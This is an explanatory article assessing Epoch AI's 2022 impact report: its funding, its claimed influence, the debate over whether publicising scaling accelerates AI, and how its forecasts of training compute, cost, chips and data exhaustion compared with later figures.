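# Epoch's 2022 impact report on its first year of AI trends research

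## What was the report, and what influence did it claim?

Epoch, now called Epoch AI, is a nonprofit research group that collects data on how developers build AI systems and uses the trends to forecast where the technology is heading. In February 2023 it published an impact report on its first year, which included its main findings, its evidence that people were using them, its plans for 2023 and a request for money. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, announced the report on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The forum's *Epoch AI* topic page dates his post to 2 February 2023. The post is a one-minute summary that links to a longer PDF with the details.

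The group began working together before it became an organisation. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a TIME profile, traces it to the pandemic, when Sevilla was a doctoral student in Aberdeen and noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos spent their spare time going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computing power and data each important model had used. The job was too big for two people, so Sevilla paused his PhD and called for volunteers. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* gives 2021 as the year the volunteers started. Their results came out in February 2022 as *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a study of 123 milestone systems (the "compute paper" from here on). It was well received, Sevilla sought philanthropic funding, and at a retreat in April 2022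 the group decided to become an organisation. They used a Twitter poll to help choose the name.

*Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the new group to the public in June 2022. It had seven founders: Sevilla, Villalobos, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They planned to measure trends in machine learning over the previous two decades, explain them and extrapolate them. They also planned to use tools from economics and statistics to build quantitative models of when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They would take parameter values for the models from the trends, and use the models to decide which trends were worth measuring.

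### Compute, FLOP and OOMs

Much of Epoch's work comes back to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is an amount. FLOP/s, which looks almost identical on the page, is a speed: operations per second. To see how the two fit together, take a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s. It would need 10^10 seconds, more than 300 years, to get through 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips running flat out would need about twelve days. (Chips in real training runs fall well short of their top speed, so a real run would take longer.)

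In the compute paper, the volunteers explained why they tracked compute rather than something closer to intelligence. They said many factors drive progress in AI, but compute influences all the questions people care about, has grown with surprising regularity, and can be measured.

Epoch states growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, because the numbers span such a wide range. One OOM is a factor of ten. The only comment under the EA Forum post came from a reader who knew OOM as "out of memory" and asked Epoch to spell out its acronyms. Something that grows by 0.6 OOMs a year is multiplied by 10^0.6, or about 4, each year. A doubling is log10(2), or about 0.30 OOMs, so at that rate it takes 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5 years, or six months. Over five years, the growth adds up to 3 OOMs, a thousandfold increase.

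### The request for money

Reading the report as a funding document explains both its contents and how warmly Epoch describes its own work. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records the $1,960,000 grant that was funding Epoch. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, awarded it in June 2022. According to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, the web summary of the PDF, Epoch now wanted $6.07M over two years, with about $2.64M for October 2023 to September 2024 and $3.42M for the following twelve months.

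The budget in the PDF includes about $1.16M in fees to Rethink Priorities, or 19% of what Epoch was asking for. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, so it received and held donations for Epoch, which had no charitable status of its own. It also gave Epoch operational support, so the fee was not all overhead, but it was large for a small group. The budget also covers "worldview investigations", Open Philanthropy's term for research into the big questions behind its grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* records a separate grant of $188,558 for this research.

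The report's web summary gives a staff of 13 people, equal to 9 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one), while the PDF gives 11 full-time equivalents. Epoch revised the funding figures on 14 February 2023, twelve days after the post, because it had received some donations and changed its budget forecast. The $6.07M is the revised figure.

In response to the appeal, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $6,922,565 for general support, about $850,000 more than Epoch had requested. Epoch AI's *Funders* page dates the grant to April 2023. Epoch AI wrote in its *2023 Impact Report* that its grants would cover expenses through September 2025, the end of the period in its request. Carl Shulman, who gave $100,000, was the only other donor to give $70,000 or more that spring.

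There is little sign that the evidence of impact persuaded Open Philanthropy to make the grant. Its three-sentence public note on the grant describes what Epoch studies and mentions the earlier grant, but says nothing about influence. The foundation also hardly needed a report to learn what Epoch was doing. Tom Davidson, who worked there, had advised Epoch since the launch, and Epoch's founders had named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator.

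### The evidence of influence in the report

Epoch does not regulate anyone or make grants, so most of the good it does depends on what other people do. The report's theory of impact is that other people's research, grants and policies get better because they use Epoch's findings. For that to happen, Epoch has to measure something correctly, and somebody has to read the result, change their mind, and do something better than they otherwise would have.

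As evidence of its influence, Epoch listed users and outlets including Our World in Data (a website that charts long-run global trends), an expert group at the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research institute), the AI company Anthropic, The Economist and MIT Technology Review. It also counted about 20 citations and 350,000 impressions on Twitter for the compute paper. The web summary adds a testimonial from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, who called Epoch underrated and liked that its staff "meticulously analyze empirical trends" where others speculate.

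Most of the report's evidence bears on whether anyone read Epoch's work. A Twitter impression means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen. A chart in The Economist is better evidence, since journalists judged the data good enough to print, but it doesn't show what readers did next. The OECD group, GovAI and Anthropic are the most interesting names listed because people there advise governments or train models, but they could use Epoch's numbers without changing a decision. The report seldom gives examples of a grantmaker or an official who changed plans after reading Epoch's work, which would be better evidence of influence.

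There is also a problem of timing. The compute paper, the most cited thing Epoch had to show, came out two months before Epoch existed and four months before the first Open Philanthropy grant. Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had all featured it by the time Sevilla and colleagues announced the organisation in June 2022. So a good part of the first year's impact had happened before the first year's money arrived. As a track record, that is fine. People who do this well unpaid in their spare time look like a sensible bet for a grant. As a measure of what $1.96M had bought, it counts for very little. (In fairness, citations are slow, and a paper from late 2022 could hardly have gathered many by February 2023. But the compute paper kept its place for years. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla still called it the group's most cited paper.)

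### Later evidence

In its 2023 report, Epoch AI made a bolder claim than it had the year before, that of "a direct impact on government policies". As evidence, it gave consultations with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a discussion of its work in a UK government paper on frontier AI, and a submission to a House of Lords inquiry on language models. These show that Epoch dealt with governments, but it named no policy that its work had changed, so "direct impact" is too strong for the evidence it gave.

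Henshall also found that the Dutch government's official vision on generative AI cited Epoch, as did a scientific report on AI safety that the UK government had commissioned. Henshall raised the possibility that Epoch had influenced regulation too. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both set a threshold of training compute above which stricter rules apply, and Heim told Henshall that policymakers working on such rules had found Epoch's database invaluable. Heim co-founded Epoch and was still affiliated with it, so this is not independent testimony. It is plausible, though, because it would be hard to choose a threshold sensibly without a list of how much compute existing models had used, and Epoch kept the best-known public list.

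The European case is the easiest to follow in documents. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In its public Q&A on the Act, the European Commission cites Epoch for the estimate that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla gave the Commission technical guidance on how to measure a model's training compute, when a developer should notify the authorities, and when to move the threshold. They advised using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can do. They also warned that the link between compute and ability had weakened, partly because newer models benefit from extra computation while answering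 a question.

This study cannot have influenced the decision to include a threshold in the Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It was only in September that the Joint Research Centre set up the pool of 15 outside experts that produced the study. Those experts also gave input on the Commission's guidelines for developers, so Sevilla and Heim may well have influenced how officials apply the threshold.

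The best evidence for the original theory of impact comes from a funder. Epoch surveyed its audience in 2025 and published some of the replies in Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). In one, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance and policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, explained that the foundation's strategy for AI grants depends heavily on timelines, meaning estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and that its staff had been updating their analysis of them. Epoch's reports had been "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" for that work. This is very nearly the process the founders had in mind in 2022, in which somebody measures a trend, the number goes into a forecasting model, and the forecast influences where the money goes.

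Muehlhauser still did not name a grant that went differently because of Epoch's work. He also works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is Epoch's largest donor. A foundation has reasons to speak well of its grantees, but it also knows better than anyone which numbers its own staff use.

The foundation has also continued to fund Epoch AI, which lists its latest general grant, from October 2026, at $22,732,096. A renewal of that size is stronger evidence than praise in a survey.

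Other replies in the 2025 report describe similar uses. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the recent rate of software progress from an Epoch index in a model of AI timelines. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy group, relied on Epoch's data for a report on Germany's computing capacity that informed conversations with senior policymakers. Google DeepMind had commissioned a joint project with Epoch, and Rohin Shah wrote that the company was using a method from it to understand its own internal models, which supported many kinds of decisions. Epoch chose which replies to print, so they show that such uses exist but not how common they are.

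Epoch's counts of its own press coverage are less useful because they are inconsistent. In its *2024 Impact Report*, Epoch AI counted more than 200 "notable mentions" in media and reports. A year later it counted 107, which would be a drop of almost half, but called that a doubling since 2024. A doubling implies about 53 mentions in 2024, roughly a quarter of the number Epoch had published. Epoch may have become stricter about what counts as notable, but neither report defines the term.

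### Does publicising scaling encourage it?

Two days after the launch announcement in June 2022, a commenter with the username ofer questioned whether Epoch's influence would be good. Many people on the EA Forum think advanced AI could be very dangerous, and that speeding it up leaves less time to make it safe. ofer agreed that analyses of future AI could be extremely beneficial, but said that getting many people "more hyped about scaling up ML models" could be counterproductive. The Economist, for instance, had shown Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale". ofer did not claim that the article had done net harm, but asked how Epoch decided what to study and how to present it.

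Sevilla replied the same day with the publication policy, which Sevilla and colleagues had been following:

- Any member of staff can object when a colleague announces a plan to publish something.
- The staff then discuss it, and hold the piece back if they conclude that the harm outweighs the benefit.
- If they cannot agree, they ask trusted partners for advice.
- Some unpublished work goes privately to selected readers, case by case.

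Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often this had changed anything. Sevilla recalled three in-depth discussions about particular pieces, none of which led to a substantive change. But he also recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. So most of the filtering happened early and informally, where outsiders could not see it. Sevilla was uneasy about the question because an organisation with secret projects might have to lie in reply.

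Sevilla argued that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss topics like scaling. He thought that talking about it was unlikely to make the major companies invest much more, because their incentives were already huge, and that people worried about safety would benefit from seeing the best available estimates.

This seems right for the major companies. Researchers had been publishing on the link between scale and ability for years before the compute paper, and the companies knew their own training runs far better than Epoch did. But ofer had written about "many people", and the reply leaves out investors, governments and smaller developers. Some of them were certainly paying attention later. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the chief executives of Microsoft and Google had cited its data, and its list of clients includes an investment arm of Sequoia Capital, which commissioned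 research on scaling trends in 2025. None of this shows that anyone spent more on AI because of Epoch, and the evidence of benefit has the same gap. Still, it would be odd to claim that Epoch's charts had a large effect on policymakers but none on the investors who read them.

Sevilla later argued in *What is Epoch?* that publishing helps outsiders more than it helps AI companies. By default, he wrote, a few insiders know most of what is happening in AI, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. Investors are often outsiders too, so this argument does not remove the worry that publishing speeds up AI. In the same essay he conceded that many of Epoch's projects may help advance the state of the art. He wrote that Epoch's staff disagree about whether advancing AI is good, and that the organisation is neutral. It will take on work that speeds AI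 up or slows it down, provided the main purpose is public understanding. Epoch now publishes all its research by default, whereas its 2022 policy let it withhold some. In 2022 Sevilla had answered ofer mainly by arguing that the acceleration would be small. His later position allows some acceleration as a side effect, and someone with ofer's worry has much less reason to accept that answer.

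## What did it find about compute, hardware and cost, and have the figures held?

Epoch's estimate of how fast training compute grows for AI systems in general has held up well, but its estimates for the largest models were too low, mainly because of how it decided which models counted as large. The table compares the yearly growth rates in the first-year report with Epoch's later ones.

| Quantity | First-year report | Later figure |
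| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, notable models | about 4x (0.6 OOMs) | 4.4x, 2010 to 2025 |
| Training compute, largest models | about 2.5x (0.4 OOMs) | 5x since 2020 (0.7 OOMs) |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3x (0.12 OOMs) | 1.5x since 2023 (0.17 OOMs) |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 1.6x (0.2 OOMs), a forecast | 2.4x, 2016 to 2023 (0.38 OOMs) |

### How the compute study worked

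*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* covers 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. Citations take years to build up, so the volunteers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards.

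Where a paper did not give its training compute, the volunteers estimated it in one of two ways, the first of which was to count operations. When a typical language model is trained, each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about 6 operations per token, or chunk of text. About 2 of these are for making a prediction and about 4 are for working out how to adjust the parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

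The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of top speed that the chips actually reach. A thousand chips with a top speed of 10^14 FLOP/s, running for 100 days at 35% utilisation, would also perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. On the few systems where the volunteers tried both methods, the answers differed by up to about a factor of two. That is 0.3 OOMs, which is small compared with the growth in compute of nearly 8 OOMs between 2010 and 2022.

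The volunteers then plotted the logarithm of each system's compute against its publication date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this kind of plot means steady exponential growth, and its slope is the growth rate in OOMs a year. To see how uncertain the slope was, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and 2. They found three trends, given here with 95% ranges:

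- Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months (17 to 29). This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
- From 2010, as deep learning took off, it doubled about every 6 months (4 to 9).
- From late 2015, a separate group of large-scale models appeared, with 10 to 100 times the compute of ordinary ones. Compute in this group doubled about every 10 months (8 to 17).

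Splitting the models into two groups helped explain why earlier researchers had disagreed. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found, from 15 systems, that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had since stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest model of 2017. Both results make sense if a few companies sharply raised their spending around 2016 and then increased it more slowly. Amodei and Hernandez's data would have included the jump, while Lyzhov's comparison would have started after it.

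### Were the large-scale models really a separate group?

The volunteers first picked the large-scale models by eye, then chose a numerical rule to match their picks. Under this rule, a model counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. They disclosed this, listed 13 models that could reasonably have been classified either way, and wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction".

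They also tried other cut-offs, which changed little. At 0.54 standard deviations, the doubling time was about 12 months instead of 10. But two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were so far above all of these cut-offs that moving the cut-off could not fix the problem they caused. DeepMind built these Go-playing programs in 2017, and they used an enormous amount of compute for their time, most of it to simulate games. Because they came early, they made later growth look slow. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which started from the same systems, gives early outliers like these as the main reason for the slow large-scale trend.

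The author also pointed out that if large-scale models kept growing much more slowly than ordinary ones, the ordinary ones would eventually overtake them. By the compute paper's figures, ordinary models would have caught up in about eight years.

Epoch AI redid the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year (90% CI 3.7 to 4.6), almost the same as in 2022. For the largest models, it replaced the old grouping with a simpler category of frontier models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their compute grew about 5.3x a year from 2010 to 2024, but growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2x a year (90% CI 3.6 to 4.9).

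The volunteers were right in 2022 that growth at the top had slowed, but it slowed to about 4x a year rather than 2.5x. Epoch tentatively attributes the slowdown to developers having used much less computing power than they could have before 2018, which let them scale up quickly until they passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. The exact rate depends on whether the two Go programs are included. Growth after the slowdown was 4.2x a year without them and 3.3x with them.

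Epoch also checked whether its growth rate would have predicted later models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4x a year gives 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the data behind the 4x rate included GPT-4, so this is not an independent test. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates would put the largest model of March 2023 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a wide range that includes the estimate for GPT-4.

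The latest figures are slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020 (90% CI 4x to 6x). The closest match to the 2022 measurement is the figure for all notable models since 2010, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave as 4.4x a year in September 2025.

### From Minerva to Grok 4

The largest model in the impact report was Minerva, a Google language model for mathematical and scientific problems, at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. It came out at the end of June 2022. Three years later, in July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still listed in 2026 as the largest known training run. Somebody reading the report in early 2023 could have projected forward from Minerva in two ways:

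- At 4x a year, the rate for notable models, three years multiply compute by 64. That gives about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of Grok 4's total.
- At the large-scale trend's 0.4 OOMs a year, three years add 1.2 OOMs, a factor of about 16. That gives about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too low by more than ten times.

The obvious choice for predicting the largest model would have been the large-scale trend, and it does much worse.

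Minerva is an unlucky starting point, though, because GPT-4 came out less than nine months later with about seven times as much compute. Both projections were already far too low by March 2023. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute grew 25-fold in 28 months, which is almost exactly 4x a year. A projection from GPT-4 at the slower trend of 0.4 OOMs a year would have been too low by a factor of about three. The slower trend is still less accurate than the faster one, but by less than the Minerva example suggests.

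Companies may also have done larger training runs than Grok 4's that nobody outside them can measure. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but this is one commentator's guess.

Compute has kept growing, but more of it does not always produce the results developers hope for. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes late 2024 headlines about the death of scaling and many people's disappointment with GPT-4.5, a big OpenAI model from February 2025. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

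### Model sizes and chips

Epoch also studied model size, measured in parameters. It found that since 2020 developers had built many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but few in between. It suggested two reasons for this "parameter gap". Above 20 billion parameters, developers have to split a model across chips in more complicated ways, so a medium-sized model may not be worth the extra work. And after GPT-3, researchers who wanted to beat it mostly tried even larger models.

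The gap did not last. Three weeks after Epoch published its impact report, Meta released its LLaMA models, including ones with 33 billion and 65 billion parameters, and other developers later built more models in this range. Parameter counts have also become harder to compare because many large models are now sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. A sparse model can have a huge parameter count and still need fairly little compute to run.

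Epoch looked at 470 GPUs, the type of chip that most developers use for training, and found that performance per dollar had grown by 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. In 2023, Epoch AI found a slightly shorter doubling time of 2.1 years for GPUs designed for machine learning. It also found that chips could run about ten times faster on numbers stored with fewer digits, a gain that the long-run trend leaves out. The November 2026 dashboard shows growth of 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOMs.

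These figures measure slightly different things. The 2022 study followed GPUs in general, including those for gaming, while the dashboard tracks how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips buys each quarter. That amount was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. AI developers have done better than 0.12 OOMs a year would suggest, but three years of data with one big jump are weak evidence of a trend.

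The impact report also projected that GPU performance would reach a limit around 2030, because transistors cannot keep shrinking. Epoch later studied other limits and got very different dates. In 2023 it estimated that chips of the current type could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching a ceiling. Efficiency had been doubling about every three years, and at that pace the ceiling was more than twenty years away.

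Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes a much closer problem. In training runs above about 10^28 FLOP, current types of chips start to spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. That is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so developers would reach it in 2027 if training compute grows 5x a year. Faster memory and faster connections between chips would raise the limit.

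### What the largest runs cost

To estimate costs in dollars, Epoch AI divided each system's training compute by the number of operations that a dollar of hardware performs over its working life. It assumed that developers replace their chips after two years and run them at 35% utilisation. Minerva had the highest estimated cost, at about $3.3M. This figure is low because it covers only the chips' share of the final training run, and leaves out electricity, networking, staff and failed experiments. Epoch also used average GPU prices, although the data-centre GPUs in its sample delivered about 2.5 times less performance per dollar than average.

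Training cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% CI 0.37 to 0.56) across all 124 systems in the study, and by 0.2 (90% CI 0.1 to 0.4) across the 25 large-scale ones. Epoch forecast future growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (90% CI 0.1 to 0.3) because it expected spending growth to slow. After correcting for biases in the cost estimates, it started the forecast from $380M in 2025 rather than from Minerva's $3.3M, and concluded that a single training run would cost 1% of US GDP in about 2040.

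A more careful study found faster growth. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that costs had risen by 2.4x a year since 2016, or 0.38 OOMs (90% CI 2.0x to 2.9x). They used prices for the hardware that developers had actually trained on, spread the cost over time as the hardware lost value, and added networking and energy. By this method GPT-4 cost $40M. (Buying all the hardware for it would have cost about $800M, which matters more to a company without a data centre.)

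The samples also differ. The earlier large-scale group contained 25 systems that stood out from the average, with the expensive Go programs near the start. Cottier and colleagues used 41 models that had each been among the ten largest by compute at release. When they left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate, the growth rate rose to about 3x a year.

So 0.2 OOMs a year was too low for the period before 2024. The forecast of a run's cost did better because it started from a high figure, $380M at the start of 2025. At 0.2 OOMs a year, the largest run would cost about $760M in July 2026. Growth of 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40M gives about $740M for the same date. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charted Epoch's data up to July 2026 and found that the record cost had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Both projections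 look somewhat high against that, unless companies have not disclosed more expensive runs.

Epoch's dashboard now shows costs growing 3.5x a year. This is consistent with its other figures, because if compute grows 5x a year and chips improve 1.49x, costs would grow about 3.4x. The rate is harder to reconcile with Poleg's chart, since growth of 3.5x a year since GPT-4 would have raised the record cost about 65-fold. Either the record has recently grown more slowly than the trend, or the public data lacks the most expensive runs.

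### The longest worthwhile training run

Developers can also get more compute by training for longer, but *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that runs would probably last less than 14 to 15 months, because a competitor who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake any longer run.

The simplest version of the argument considers only hardware. Suppose a developer wants to do as much computation as possible by a fixed date and must buy all its chips at the start. Starting earlier gives it more time but worse chips. If chips improve at a continuous rate g, a run of L years performs operations in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. With performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, g is about 0.28, so the best length is about 3.6 years (the table in *The longest training run* has 3.55). Including software improvements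 shortens this to 1.22 years, the source of the 14 to 15 months. Including growing budgets as well shortens it to about two and a half months for a developer that cannot upgrade its hardware during the run.

A group in a 2023 mentorship programme that Epoch ran with Harvard students tested the idea in *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. They reported that researchers do not generally try to get the most computation per dollar and give little thought to waiting for better hardware. They concluded that the model was flawed but that its upper limits were still plausible. This seems fair, because a company that ignores the best length for a run can still have good reasons not to train one AI model for three years.

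Epoch later returned to the question in *Longest training run*, with data on 38 large language models and newer estimates of the trends. Epoch warned that compute growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer. It had found that since 2018, the chips in frontier training runs had become 1.41x faster each year, the number of chips used had grown 1.69x a year, and the length of runs had grown 1.53x a year. Without longer runs, compute would grow only about 2.4x a year, unless developers added chips faster to make up for it. The dashboard, by contrast, describes current trends as likely to continue through 2030. But 2.4x a year is almost exactly the large-scale trend from 2022, so a rate that was far too slow for Grok 4 could still be about right for the end of the decade.

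## What did it find about data and algorithms, and have the figures held?

Better AI models also come from more data and better algorithms, and Epoch's findings on these have held up less well than its figures on compute. It expected high-quality text to run out in 2024, which was too early. It also found that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months. Later estimates have been both higher and lower, and researchers now disagree about what the figure measures.

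Both findings rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. DeepMind researchers fitted the best-known one in 2022, while developing a language model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their experiments. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. As compute grows, the best choice is to raise both in equal proportion, so the ideal amount of data grows with the square root of compute. With a hundred times more compute, for example, the ideal amount of data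 is about ten times larger.

### When would the data run out?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected the amount of data in the world and the size of the largest training datasets to find the year when the two would meet.

Epoch estimated the stock of text in five ways, including multiplying the number of internet users by the number of words each might write in a year, and scaling up from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Combined, the five estimates gave about 7 × 10^14 words, with a 90% range from 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16. Reaching the top of that range would take something like recording every text message, phone call and video meeting. The stock was growing about 7% a year. The largest training dataset had about 2 × 10^12 words, and datasets were growing about 69% a year, doubling every 16 months.

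The stock of text was about 370 times the largest dataset, and that ratio was shrinking by a factor of 1.69 / 1.07 = 1.58 each year. As a rough estimate, datasets would therefore catch up with the stock in about 13 years, in 2035. Villalobos and colleagues used ranges instead of single numbers and got a median of 2032. They also made a second projection, using Epoch's forecast of training compute and the scaling law to calculate the ideal dataset size. Datasets eventually grow more slowly in this projection, so the text lasts until 2040.

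Epoch estimated the supply of high-quality text from the kinds of text developers were already using. Books, scientific papers and code made up roughly 30% to 50% of the best datasets, so Epoch estimated how much of these existed and scaled up to a total of 9 × 10^12 words, only four or five times the size of the largest dataset at the time.

The table sets the single years in the impact report beside the medians and 90% ranges in the original paper.

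| Type of data | Impact report | Projected from past dataset growth | Projected from compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality text | 2024 | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2040 | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

Epoch's choice of years is odd. Its 2040 date for low-quality text matches the projection from compute, while its 2046 date for images matches the projection from past growth, and each is the later of the two projections. Using past growth for both would have given 2032 for text and 2046 for images, and using compute for both would have given 2040 and 2038. The single years also leave out ranges that span 11 to 26 years, although the date that proved wrong, the one for high-quality text, had a narrow range.

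### The 2024 revision

In June 2024, the year high-quality text had been projected to run out, the group published a new version. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the effective stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens and that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's web version of the paper gives that range of dates as an 80% confidence interval. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so the old estimate of 9 trillion words comes to about 12 trillion tokens, and the new estimate is about 25 times as large.

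Part of the increase came from a different view of quality. In 2022 the group assumed that high-quality data came from a fixed mix of sources, so the amount of web text it counted as high-quality depended on how many books, papers and lines of code existed. In 2024 it started from all public text and adjusted for quality. The group had already warned in the 2022 paper that better ways of extracting good text from low-quality sources could make its forecast wrong. The new estimate also allowed for developers training a model on the same text several times, whereas the old one counted each word once.

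Another change pushed the date the other way. Developers often train small models on far more data than the scaling law suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. In the revised paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this practice, called overtraining, could bring the date forward by one or two years.

When datasets double every 16 months, an error by a factor of 25 shifts the forecast by only about six years. The revised paper estimates that including closed social media platforms and private messages would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens but, for the same reason, delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Training on people's messages would also seriously violate their privacy, and no single company holds them all.

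### Has a shortage slowed progress?

By 2026, the first year in the revised range, some prominent people had already said the data had run out. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes and disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI developers had exhausted all human data, and the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world had reached "peak data". OECD's *Rethinking AI data* reports that developers are short of data they can use, even though Common Crawl had more than 300 billion pages in early 2026 and private databases hold even more.

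A data shortage has probably had some effect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data is already reducing the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On this view, AI would have progressed faster in 2025 with more internet text, but developers kept up the overall pace with new techniques such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, such as coding problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model's own attempts become the training data, so developers need good tasks and a way to check the answers more than they need more web pages.

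Forethought does not measure how much the shortage slowed progress, but the overall pace is easier to check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale of ability. The best models were improving by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. The method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so this is only modest evidence that progress sped up, but it makes a large slowdown in that period unlikely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that developers increasingly get their improvements from work after pre-training.

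Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write to train other models, has helped less clearly. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that it could make the stock of data practically infinite, but they were unsure how useful it would be. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, which summarises the evidence in the AI Index Report 2026, mixing synthetic and real data can speed up pre-training, but the resulting models are no better than those trained on high-quality real data. Purely synthetic training works only in narrow or small-scale settings.

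The 2024 date was wrong, and the later one is still open. The basic argument, that datasets were growing much faster than the supply of human text, still looks right, but it could not show that AI progress would slow when the text ran short.

### Sharing out the credit for better image recognition

Epoch's main finding on algorithms came from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They studied models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scored by the share of photos they label correctly. They wanted to know how much compute, data and better methods had each contributed to the improvement since 2012.

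Nobody can look up the quality of an algorithm in a table, so they inferred it from the date. They fitted a model in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. Effective compute is:

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(compute)

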